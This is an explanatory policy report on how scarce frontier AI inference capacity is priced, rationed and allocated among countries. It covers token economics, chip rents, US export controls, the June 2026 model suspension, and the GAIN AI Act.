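# Allocating scarce frontier AI capacity among countries

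## What is being allocated, and what would a good allocation have to achieve?

Allocating frontier AI capacity means deciding which countries can run frontier AI models, and how much, when there is too little computing power for everyone who wants to use them. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. A small number of companies develop these models and sell access to customers at home and abroad. The models run on specialised chips in large data centres, and the computing power of these chips is called compute. Training a model, which means adjusting its internal numbers (its parameters) using large amounts of data, takes compute. So does inference, which means running the trained model to answer requests. Frontier AI capacity is the ability to run inference on frontier models at scale, which requires chips, electric power, data centres and permission to use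 the model.

### Why one user's answer costs another user's time

A language model takes in and produces text as tokens, chunks that are often parts of words, and companies price its use by the token. In *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI worked out what an answer costs on a rack of 72 linked Nvidia chips. Its example was Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, meaning its developer has published the parameters and anyone with enough chips can run it.

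The work has two stages. In the first, prefill, the chips process the whole request at once and keep the intermediate results in fast memory, in what is called the KV cache. In the second, decode, they produce the answer one token at a time. For each new token, they must again read the model's parameters (about 500 gigabytes for Kimi K2.6) and the request's KV cache from memory.

Reading 500 gigabytes to give one person one more piece of a word would be very wasteful, so operators group users into batches. A single reading of the parameters then serves everybody in the batch. For requests of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, Epoch AI's model gives the time to serve a batch of *B* users as roughly

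time in milliseconds = the larger of (869 + 0.5*B*) and 1.5*B*

The first expression is the time spent moving data. Most of that time is spent reading the parameters about a thousand times, which takes as long for one user as for hundreds. The second is the time spent calculating, which grows with every user. With 100 users, the rack finishes in about 0.9 seconds and produces about 109,000 tokens a second. With 870 users, it takes 1.3 seconds and produces six times as many tokens a second. Beyond that point, batching more users together doesn't increase total output, so with 1,740 users each person's answer arrives half as fast as with 870. With inputs of 25,000 tokens, a common size when AI agents write code, total output stops increasing at about 130 users.

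Real racks fall short of this. After fitting the model to 111 benchmark runs, Epoch AI lowered its estimate of a rack's output on the shorter requests from 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000. At that rate, one answer of 1,000 tokens takes up 2.5 milliseconds of all 72 chips' time. Memory is also a limit, because the cache grows with every token. When memory fills up, according to *Simulate Before You Scale*, the serving software interrupts requests already under way and must recompute or reload their caches before they can resume.

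Economists call a good rival when one person's use of it leaves less for others. Inference is rival in this sense, though an extra user takes little from the others until capacity runs short. A model's parameters, like ordinary software, are a file that can be copied cheaply without taking anything from the people who already have it, but running each copy is expensive. Publishing the parameters therefore removes the need for permission but not the need for chips. A government can stockpile chips but cannot save their idle hours for later, so an emergency reserve has to consist of spare hardware or a claim on machines that are already running for someone else.

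### Chips, hours and permission

Countries can receive frontier AI capacity as chips, hours in a data centre, or permission to use a particular model. Different parties control each of these.

A few companies design most AI chips, and even fewer manufacture them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI compute, that Google and Amazon supply much of the rest, and that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. Governments influence where chips go through export controls, laws that require official permission before a good, technology or service goes to foreigners. A country has more control over chips on its own soil than over capacity it rents, but it needs a working data centre to use them. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a large data centre takes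 about 22 months to go from project approval to running chips in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. Owners then replace the chips and servers every three to six years, so a one-off grant of hardware provides capacity only after a delay and for a limited time.

Hours of chip time belong to whoever owns the data centre, mostly American technology companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Most of the companies that develop frontier models rent their chips, so they compete for hours with every other tenant, including foreign ones. Epoch AI also estimates that less than half of the world's AI compute probably goes to frontier developers. The supply of frontier inference therefore depends partly on what the owners do with the rest.

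Permission to use a model comes first from its developer, which can decide whom to serve if it keeps the parameters private. It can serve them directly or through the large cloud companies, which offer models from OpenAI and Anthropic alongside open-weight ones. OpenAI and Anthropic have both limited their strongest cybersecurity models to chosen partners. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (July 2026) reported that the White House had begun to determine which companies and other bodies could use the newest models. The report relied on two unnamed people familiar with the matter, and a White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve private companies' releases.

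A country can have one of these things and lack the others. A country that has chips but lacks permission can still run open-weight models and whatever it trains itself. If it has permission but no chips, its users can buy tokens from a data centre abroad for as long as the data centre's owner, the model's developer and the governments with authority over them allow it. Negotiators of large deals therefore tend to bargain over several of these things together. Elly Rostoum writes in an opinion piece for the think tank CEPA that when Washington considered letting the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 or more advanced Nvidia chips a year, the talks centred on where the chips would be located, who would operate them and what obligations would come with access.

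### Where the compute is

The United States has most of the world's frontier AI capacity. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records, as of 27 October 2026, that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, which leaves about 18% for all other countries. Phillips-Robins and colleagues give a similar American share for 2025, about three-quarters, and put the European Union below 5%. They found no major publicly known concentration of working AI chips in Australia, Italy or South Korea, which are all relatively wealthy American allies.

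Estimates of a country's compute depend partly on how researchers assign data centres to countries. A Microsoft data centre in Finland counts towards Finland's total if they go by location, and towards the United States' if they go by owner. Smuggling makes China's total especially uncertain. Epoch AI's count of chip owners excludes smuggled chips, though its median estimate is that they made up roughly a third of China's compute by the end of 2025.

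Neither count shows who uses the machines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) acknowledges this limit in its own data, since many of the systems it lists are open to remote customers through cloud services. A hospital in Nairobi can send its requests to Virginia, so concentration does not by itself shut anyone out. It does affect who sets the terms of access, because a country with few chips of its own gets its frontier AI from foreign companies and under foreign laws.

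### Scarcity and security

A country may lack access to a frontier model because capacity is scarce, or because the supplier or its government does not trust the country, even when there is enough capacity. These problems need different remedies. More chips or a better rule for sharing them can solve scarcity, but a refusal on security grounds ends only when the recipient becomes more trusted, the safeguards improve or the government revises its view of the danger.

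Anthropic has responded to scarcity by cutting customers' quotas at peak hours and encouraging them to move work to quieter times, Epoch AI reported in May 2026. Epoch AI estimated then that demand was growing faster than supply. Scarcity can also exclude users through price. Epoch AI expects the largest models to become more expensive in a shortage, with everyday users moving to smaller and cheaper ones. A ministry that could no longer afford the largest models would have no decision to appeal, because no one would have refused it access.

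The clearest case of access being restricted for security came on 12 June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had to switch both models off for all customers to comply. Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) explains that Anthropic could not reliably apply a rule based on nationality. A lack of chips played no part, since the same machines had been serving those customers earlier that day.

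A rough way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the refusal would stand if supply doubled. The quotas would probably go, but the June order would have stayed. Some rules combine both concerns. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, American policy on exporting Nvidia's H200 chip to China requires a showing that the sales will not reduce the semiconductor capacity available to American customers. This is a scarcity condition within a security rule, so a Chinese buyer refused under it might not know whether the reason was scarcity or security. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a policy paper from a Washington think tank, argues that limited chip supply also gives the United States more leverage and more reason to direct each chip to its most valuable use.

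### Stable, legitimate and safe

An allocation is **stable** if its members would rather keep to it than break it. Each member compares what it gets from the scheme with its outside option, which is what it could get by leaving and relying on itself or another supplier. It also weighs the gains from defecting, which means breaking or evading the rules by hoarding, smuggling, reselling or cutting off a partner. The condition applies to givers as much as to receivers. A country rich in chips must still prefer to share when its own companies are short, which is when it gives up the most by sharing. A scheme that has run only when capacity was plentiful has therefore not been shown to be stable.

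An allocation is **legitimate** if those who get less have good reason to accept it. This is different from whether they do accept it, since a country with no alternative may put up with almost any terms, and a country with a generous share may still complain. The reasons can lie in the shares themselves or in how they were decided, for instance by a rule published beforehand and applied equally to friends and rivals.

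An allocation is **safe** if it does not lead to more misuse, theft or racing than would occur without it. Misuse includes cyberattacks carried out with a model's help. Theft includes stealing a model's parameters and unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs to copy part of its ability. Racing means speeding up one's own frontier development, at the expense of caution, to avoid falling behind. These aims can conflict, because restricting access leaves fewer people able to misuse a model but gives those excluded a motive to race.

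An allocation can pass one test and fail another. Poor countries may stick to a bad bargain because they have no alternative, which makes it stable but not legitimate. Equal shares for every country might be easy to justify but collapse in the first shortage.

The June order brought safety, stability and legitimacy into conflict. Its purpose was safety, as Anthropic believed the government feared that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards. *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (The News International, 2026) reports that the order applied equally to Canada, France, Germany, the United Kingdom, Japan and Italy, despite their intelligence-sharing agreements with Washington, and that French and German intelligence agencies are now working with European companies. The timing does not prove that the order caused this, but a sudden cut-off gives countries a strong reason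 to build up an outside option, which weakens stability. The order's legitimacy was also disputed. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", but held that this order did not meet that standard. The letter had given no details of the security concern.

Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in the outcome, disputed even the gain in safety, saying that other public models could already find the same software flaws. Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review. Allied governments regained access after 18 days, but without any assurance that it would last.

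## Is frontier AI capacity scarce, and will it stay so?

Frontier AI capacity was scarce for most of 2026. AI companies limited how much their customers could use, and rents for AI chips rose until October. In November, rents for the newest chips fell. Whether the shortage is ending depends on how fast demand grows compared with supply, and on which buyers get the new supply.

### Counting tokens

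For its May 2026 estimate, Epoch AI counted 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million GB300s as of the end of 2025. These are two of Nvidia's most advanced chips, and together they made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI assumed that all of them were in racks of 72 and ran Kimi K2.6 fast enough to give each user at least 35 tokens a second. Kimi K2.6 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5 had in August 2025. Epoch AI guesses that it is much smaller than GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, so the same chips would probably produce fewer tokens running the best closed models.

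There were about 27,000 GB200 racks. For requests of 8,000 tokens, each could produce 400,000 output tokens a second, or about 11 billion for all of them. The 21,000 GB300 racks, which calculate faster, bring the total to about 20 billion. The total falls to 6 billion for requests of 25,000 tokens and to 500 million for requests of 128,000 tokens, a length that long coding sessions can reach. Output falls by a factor of 40 when requests are 16 times as long because the chips have more input to process for each answer, and because the work of relating tokens to one another grows with the square of the request's length.

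Demand is harder to measure. Google's token traffic has been growing about tenfold a year, as has the newsletter Exponential View's estimate for all providers. Epoch AI also estimated how many tokens would be used if every programmer who uses AI daily, roughly half of the world's 30 million software engineers, used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple. Meta's employees averaged about 1 million output tokens a day, and the $300 daily allowance of some Apple engineers would buy about 25 million from Kimi K2.6. At those rates, the programmers would use between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second.

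Epoch AI expects supply to grow about 3.4-fold a year, through more chips and better ones. If demand grows tenfold, the ratio of demand to supply rises by a factor of 10/3.4, or about 2.9, every year. Starting from balance, demand would be 2.9 times supply after one year, 8.7 times after two and 25 times after three. If supply *S* starts out larger than demand *D*, the time until demand overtakes it is

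years = ln(*S*/*D*) / ln(10/3.4)

Applied to Epoch AI's ranges, the formula gives these times:

| Tokens per request | Supply (output tokens a second) | If demand starts at 200 million | If demand starts at 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 4.3 years | 1.5 years |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 3.2 years | 5 months |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 10 months | already 8 times supply |

The middle row fits best, because Epoch AI assumed requests of about 25,000 tokens when it estimated the programmers' demand. Even in that row, the shortage could begin within months or after three years. Errors in the chip count matter less than errors in the growth rates. Adding the other 60% of the world's AI compute would multiply supply by 2.5 but delay the shortage by only ten months. If demand grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, the five months in the table would become about a year, and the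 3.2 years would become almost nine.

Epoch AI calls its estimates "highly uncertain", mainly because of uncertainty about demand. Nobody outside the companies knows how large the models behind the token counts are, so small, cheap models may account for much of the tenfold growth. Many providers also changed their prices over the period, which affected how much people used. More efficient models have opposing effects, since they attract new uses but also let small models take over work from large ones.

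The demand figures also assume current prices. Nobody will observe demand at 25 times supply, because prices would rise or companies would ration capacity long before that, and both happened in 2026.

### Rationing by plan and by hour

In March 2026 Anthropic made the usage allowance on its free, Pro and Max plans run out faster on weekdays between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time. An Anthropic employee said that about 7% of users would hit limits they would not have hit before, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported. Pro subscribers lost the most, while only about 2% of those on the largest Max plan would see a real difference. Anthropic set these limits by plan and hour, without regard to nationality. They can still favour some countries unintentionally, because the restricted hours cover the American morning and the European afternoon but fall at night in East Asia.

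In May, Anthropic lifted the peak-hour limits on its coding tool for Pro and Max subscribers. It had just rented all of Colossus 1, a data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips that belongs to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company. The timing is what we would expect if a shortage of chips had caused the limits.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, began limiting free users of its app and website in November. Some ran out of their daily allowance in under two hours, and others could not continue conversations that had been inactive for a week (Yicai Global, *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power*, 2026). The company told users that the limits were due to a lack of computing power. Weekly use of its V4.1 Flash model on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, had risen from 15.8 trillion tokens in mid-September to 59.2 trillion in mid-November (冀, *调用量冲上全球第一，DeepSeek开始对免费用户“限额”了*,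 2026). DeepSeek's service had also failed at least five times since the start of October, once for five hours.

DeepSeek applied separate rules to developers who pay by the token. Ordinary users could not pay inside the app, and some complained that they would gladly have done so. DeepSeek's founder had told investors in July that computing power was the company's main constraint. The shortage is partly a security matter, because American export controls restrict the chips that Chinese companies can use, so a larger global supply of chips would not necessarily give DeepSeek more of them.

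Neither company's limits show how large the unmet demand was. Both companies protected the customers who paid most, so the shortage fell on people who had to wait or use another model.

### What chip rents show

Rents give a more continuous measure of scarcity. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that the one-year contract rent for an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* adds that customers had taken all the on-demand rental capacity for every type of chip. TrendForce relayed a report that a server with H200 chips in China, bought for 2.45 million yuan in February 2025, was worth 3 million after more than a year of use.

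Rental prices kept rising into the autumn. By early September, renting an H100 cost $3.28 an hour on Ornn, a platform for trading compute, 22% more than a month earlier. Buyers who could not get newer chips were turning to older ones, according to *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand rates for four Nvidia chips by 17% to 21% from 1 October, according to *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* (Scott, 2026).

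Contract rents for the B300 and GB300 then fell by 10% in November, the first monthly fall on record for most of those contracts, according to SemiAnalysis data reported in *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. The Information reported that rents on some multi-year contracts had fallen by 30% to 40% within weeks. *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), 财联社's summary of that report, lists more expensive financing and delays in building data centres among the causes. Both would reduce orders for chips without reducing the need for tokens. Brokers also told The Information that some AI start-ups had rented more servers than they needed and were quietly looking for tenants (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*).

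The fall started from a high level. On 24 November the H200 rented for $6.53 an hour on Ornn, 16% below its peak earlier that month but still 43% above its early September price, according to 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026). Another data company, Silicon Data, found that renting a B200 for immediate use cost 28% more in November than in May, as 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* reported.

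The six-month rise in rents allows a rough check on Epoch AI's growth rates. At those rates, demand at constant prices would have outgrown supply by about 70% between May and November. The 28% rise in rents is consistent with demand outgrowing supply, but it is small enough to suggest that buyers cut back readily when prices rise, or that demand is growing by less than tenfold a year. The check is rough because rents are uncertain. In mid-October one index of completed deals put the H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

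Musk attributed the November figures to averaging prices across two markets. He said rents were falling for clusters of fewer than about 5,000 chips without fast connections between them, and rising steeply for large clusters with high-quality networks. SpaceX's own average rent was still rising, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). Musk has an interest in this explanation because SpaceX rents out large clusters. SemiAnalysis independently supported his claim about small clusters, reporting that SpaceX had cut its price for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200 and B300, from $15 or more an hour to between $10 and $12. There is little evidence besides Musk's word that rents for large clusters were rising steeply.

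Musk was also looking to rent GB300 chips for answering requests to SpaceX's Grok model, so that SpaceX could keep the unrented part of its Colossus 2 data centre for training. IT之家's *马斯克在线急租现成的英伟达GB300算力，专供Grok推理* (2026) reports that he wanted chips that were already running and refused any capacity due to come online later.

A country that only wants to run models may not need an expensive cluster of the kind used for training. Training a frontier model takes many closely connected chips, but in Epoch AI's calculation, each rack of 72 chips serves users on its own. A cluster of 5,000 GB200s is about 69 racks. If each rack produces 400,000 tokens a second, the cluster could produce about 28 million output tokens a second on short requests, roughly a fifth of what Epoch AI estimates Google produces across all its products. Cheaper small clusters therefore make it easier to run open-weight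 models. They help less with access to closed models, because the developer still decides how to divide its own chips between training and serving customers.

### Contracts signed before the chips arrive

Most new capacity never reaches the open rental market because of how it is financed. Companies usually borrow to fill a data centre with chips, and their lenders want to know who will pay to use them. The companies therefore sign customers to "take-or-pay" contracts, under which the customer pays whether or not it uses the chips. SemiAnalysis found that these contracts most commonly last five years, and that lenders require either such a contract or a guarantee from a hyperscaler (one of the largest cloud companies) with a strong credit rating. The hyperscalers and the biggest AI developers can meet these conditions, but start-ups usually can't, and a health ministry that wants 2,000 chips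 for a year would also struggle to.

As a result, contracts of up to five years absorbed almost all new chips in 2026, and the market for terms under three years nearly stopped. SemiAnalysis also found existing customers renewing H100 contracts from two or three years earlier at the original price, some until 2028, according to a summary by GMT8Press. New customers had to compete for the few chips left, and in a market that small, a modest change in supply can move the price a lot in either direction.

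SemiAnalysis interprets the November fall as a return to normal trading after months with few deals, and sees no weakening of demand. Sellers had begun to offer capacity for 2027. An Nvidia programme with smaller cloud companies is bringing more than 600 megawatts online, mostly for contracts of one to three years. SpaceX is building 3 gigawatts and plans to rent some of it out on short terms. About 300 megawatts more became available when foreign customers lost their leases under a new American export rule in November. Lim (2026), in *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified*, describes the rule as stopping overseas data centres from supplying advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China.

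Those 300 megawatts equal the whole of Colossus 1, and they became available without any new construction. The rule eased scarcity for the remaining customers by shutting out others on security grounds. Parekh (2026), in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, expects American developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI to benefit in the short term. Rents can therefore fall in the United States while the shortage worsens in China. The gain to everyone else happens only once, whereas demand keeps growing.

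SpaceX may soon have more capacity to lease, because Anthropic reportedly does not plan to renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200 chips. Neither company has confirmed this, and the reason is unclear. Anthropic may need less compute, but it is equally possible that better chips are arriving, since its agreement with Amazon was to provide nearly a gigawatt of new capacity by the end of 2026.

### Last year's ability and this year's

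Even if rents keep falling, access to the newest models may stay scarce. *Cut Off*, by Anton Leicht, argues that the cost of running a model of a given ability falls quickly while the cost of the newest abilities has been rising for years, and that people who expect AI to become abundant confuse the two. A model as capable as Mythos, the cybersecurity model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, may be very cheap to run a year later, but the next such model will not necessarily be cheaper than Mythos was.

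Leicht's second step is that having the newest model matters. Cheap access to last year's model is of little use to a bank defending its software against an attacker with this year's, or to a firm whose rivals use the best one. Leicht calls access to a frontier model "a zero-sum game" because inference, unlike ordinary software, is rival, meaning that one customer's use leaves less for others. A developer that is short of chips has less reason to seek foreign buyers. It may serve the buyers who can earn the most revenue from its tokens, or the US government may require it to serve domestic buyers first. Leicht doubts that European businesses or most governments would do well in either case.

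One argument against him is that developers have often charged less for better models, as Epoch AI points out. OpenAI's GPT-4o cost a quarter to a sixth as much per token at launch as GPT-4 had, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost half as much as Claude 2. Also, one user's access reduces another's only while the chips are at capacity. When a batch has spare room, serving one more user adds little cost. Supply also more than triples over a year. The March limits on Claude affected a small share of users and lasted about two months.

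Substitutes matter more than either of these points. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* compared eleven open-weight models with eight closed ones in September 2026 and found that the cheapest suitable open-weight model completed a task for about a fifth of the cost of a closed model of comparable intelligence. Open-weight models trail the frontier by some months, but last winter's best model may be good enough for summarising medical records or answering questions about taxes. The largest models could then be reserved for jobs such as programming, where Epoch AI thinks better models justify a high price.

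The disagreement is about the frontier premium, the gap in usefulness between the best models and the cheap or open alternatives. If the premium is small, a country can go without the best models during a shortage with little harm. Leicht is most convincing where someone is competing directly against a user of the newest model, as in cyber defence, and least convincing about routine public services. His price claim is weaker than he makes it sound, but his argument can hold without it, because the newest model is scarce whenever demand exceeds what its developer has the chips to serve, even if it doesn't get more expensive each year.

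### When a shortage becomes a matter for governments

For most of 2026 the shortage was a commercial problem, which companies handled with prices, quotas and new leases. It becomes a matter of public policy when money can no longer buy capacity in time. In early December 2026 a buyer could still reserve 20,000 GB300 chips from February 2027. At $10 an hour each, the bottom of SpaceX's range for small clusters, they would cost about $1.75 billion a year. A rich state could find that sum in an emergency, but many poor states could not. For them, a shortage would become a policy matter much sooner, while the market was still working well for others.

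High prices alone would not be enough. The frontier premium would also have to be large for work that is a state's responsibility, such as protecting hospitals and power grids from attackers who have the newest models. If open-weight models are good enough for that work, a government needs only ordinary chips, which became easier to rent in November.

The shortage would become a dispute between governments if rationing began to depend on a customer's country. Anthropic's and DeepSeek's limits did not openly do this, but a rule that put domestic customers first would, and a ministry abroad could not avoid it by paying more.

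According to Epoch AI's figures, demand could pass supply within months, far less time than it takes to build a large data centre. If a government waits for the shortage before it acts, all the capacity it could use in the next two years will already be serving others.

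## Who decides today which countries get chips and models?

The United States government decides which countries may buy chips, and sellers choose among the buyers it permits. Developers normally decide which countries get their models, but in June 2026 the government showed that it could overrule a developer within hours. Nearly all of these government decisions are based on security, except for a few conditions that put American buyers ahead of Chinese ones when chips are short.

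### How export licences sort countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, runs the export controls. For some destinations it requires a licence and announces beforehand how it will treat applications. Under a "presumption of denial" it will normally refuse, while under "case-by-case review" it weighs each application on its merits. For many other destinations it requires no licence. American law also covers chips made abroad with American technology, so the Bureau can control the sale of a Taiwanese-made Nvidia chip to a buyer in Malaysia.

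The rules measure chips by total processing performance, or TPP. This is how many trillion operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 and H200 can both perform about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives each a TPP of about 15,800. Because TPP adds up across chips, regulators can set one limit for a whole data centre or country, whatever mixture of chips it holds.

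US export rules sort countries into lettered groups. The most restricted, Country Group D:5, contains those under a US arms embargo, including China. Groups D:1 and D:4 contain other countries that concern the US government, and D:4 includes the Gulf states.

### The tiers that never took effect

In January 2025, in the last days of Joe Biden's presidency, the Bureau published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It was a plan to allocate chips worldwide that gave different tiers of countries different access rights.

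The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 partners, including the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, which could import chips without a numerical limit. The bottom tier consisted of the arms-embargoed countries and Macau, to which the Bureau would keep refusing exports. Each country in the middle tier, which covered everyone else, could import a total of 790 million TPP from 2025 through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s at 15,800 TPP each. A government that signed a security agreement with Washington could double its cap.

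Two exceptions loosened the caps. A single buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without using any of its country's allocation. Large cloud companies from top-tier countries could also apply for a general authorisation, which required them to keep at least three-quarters of their AI computing power in top-tier countries and no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. American companies had to keep at least half in the United States.

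The rule also introduced controls on the parameters of closed models, as the law firm Hogan Lovells explained in *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). A developer would have needed permission to copy its strongest closed model to a data centre in much of the world, even if the chips were already there.

The Bureau intended the caps to keep advanced AI from "malicious actors" while supplying countries and companies that accepted its security conditions, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2025). But the caps also worked as quotas, and they took no account of need. India, with 1.4 billion people, would have had the same basic cap as Iceland, with about 400,000. One advantage was that the caps were public, so every government could compare its own with everyone else's.

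Exporters had to begin complying with most of the rule on 15 May 2025. That month the new administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, after industry and American partners and allies protested, as the law firm Morrison Foerster recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Bureau formally rescinded the rule 18 months later, in November 2026.

### Deals for some, an open market for others

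Once the tiers were gone, a buyer in Kenya or Poland needed no American licence for Nvidia's best chips unless its parent company was Chinese. It still needed money and had to wait its turn for scarce chips, as all buyers did. The Bureau continued to enforce the licence requirement for countries in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, as the law firm Covington (2026) noted. The Gulf states, which had the money to buy chips on a very large scale, therefore still needed Washington's approval.

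The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia negotiated for access to American chips. During Donald Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, the UAE and the United States announced a large AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and the UAE agreed to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it built at home. Washington considered allowing the UAE 500,000 chips a year, ten times what the abandoned cap would have permitted over three years. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised two state-backed companies, G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to buy the equivalent of 35,000 GB300 chips each.

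These deals gave the Gulf states far more than the tiers would have, and gave Washington investment and security promises in return. The figure of 35,000 did not come from a published formula, so other countries could not tell what they would have to offer for a similar number, or whether they would get one.

In early 2026, the Commerce Department briefly considered extending this kind of bargaining to the whole world. It drafted a rule requiring American permission for virtually all exports of AI chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026). The rule would have given Washington broad control over whether, and on what terms, other countries could build data centres for training and running models. The department withdrew the draft on 13 March, about a week after that report. An official described it as preliminary, according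 to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

The department needed no new law to write the draft, and it could revive the idea in a worse shortage. A worldwide licence requirement introduced for security would also let officials ration, because they could approve applications in any order.

### Chips for China, after American orders

By contrast, the US loosened its restrictions on chip sales to China. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security put this into effect on 15 January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which moved the H200 and similar or weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

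Most of the rule's conditions concern security. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military use, describe how the Chinese customer will screen remote users, and send samples from every shipment to an independent American laboratory. Three conditions concern scarcity:

- The exports must not delay any existing or new American order for any of the exporter's advanced chips, "taking into account normal lead times".
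- The exporter must not divert factory capacity, anywhere in the world, that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.
- The total TPP of a product sent to China and Macau must not exceed half the total TPP of the same product shipped to customers in the United States since it went on sale there.

The volume limit allows Chinese customers to receive up to half as many of a chip as American customers have received. If Americans have received 1 million H200s, Chinese customers may receive up to 500,000, or one-third of the two countries' combined total. The limit rises only when Americans buy more of the same chip, so it stops rising as they move on to newer chips, however large Chinese demand becomes.

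The condition on delays is harder to apply because it depends on what counts as a normal lead time. If every American customer already waits a year for chips, another year-long wait might count as normal, and exports could continue during a severe shortage. The condition on factory capacity is stricter. A fully booked factory can make more chips for China only by making fewer of something else, so an exporter could struggle to give an honest assurance.

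The rule also allows the American government to collect money from the sales. It covers only exports from the United States, and the laboratory tests must take place there, so a chip made in Taiwan has to enter the country before it can go to China. A separate proclamation put a 25% tariff on such imports. Covington expected the tariff to apply to these chips, which would produce roughly the 25% payment Trump had announced in December.

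American approval did not guarantee that chips would reach China. In January the Chinese government reportedly told several companies that it would not approve H200 imports, except for uses such as university research. Covington pointed out that Chinese regulators might therefore block many of the exports that American regulators allowed. China was already short of computing power, so Beijing appears to have accepted a worse shortage to help its own chip industry or reduce its dependence on American suppliers.

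### The home-first bill

The scarcity conditions in the H200 rule came from a bill in Congress, the GAIN AI Act. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, proposed it in 2025, and he and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, submitted it as an amendment to the annual defence bill. It is the most detailed rule American legislators have written for giving domestic buyers priority on AI chips. The text, printed in the Congressional Record's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), opens by stating that demand for advanced chips "far exceeds the supply" and that Americans wait many months for them.

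If a chip company agreed to sell 10,000 chips to a buyer in China, the bill would first require it to publish the price, quantity and other terms where American buyers could see them. Americans would then have at least 15 business days to ask for some or all of the chips on the same terms. A start-up might request 3,000 and a university 200, and a government website would combine small requests until they matched the quantity on offer. The seller would have to give these buyers priority over the Chinese one.

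The seller would also have to certify that it had no backlog of American requests for that chip or a comparable one, that it could not foresee the sale causing a backlog or a loss of American production capacity, and that it was not offering foreigners better terms. Without the certificate, the Bureau would have to refuse the licence. In a year like 2026, the ban on any backlog would matter far more than the 15 days, because a company whose chips had sold out could not truthfully sign the certificate and so could not make any sales to the listed countries.

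The bill gave American buyers priority but no discount, so a university would have to pay the price the Chinese buyer had agreed to. A university that could not afford the chips before would still go without them.

The bill's certificate applies only to sales to arms-embargoed countries and "countries of concern", which the bill defines as countries that host, or intend to host, a military or intelligence facility linked to an embargoed one. It would not have affected sales to France, but it probably would have affected sales to Djibouti, which has hosted a Chinese naval base since 2017, even though Djibouti also hosts an American base. Some descriptions made the bill sound broader, such as Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025), which said it would make chip exporters put American customers first.

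The Senate passed the defence bill, including the GAIN AI Act, by 77 votes to 20 in October 2025. The White House opposed the GAIN AI Act. David Sacks, its AI adviser, had urged Republican senators to drop it, and the administration feared it would undermine a strategy of flooding world markets with American technology, according to the law firm Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). Congress left the GAIN AI Act out of the final defence bill that December.

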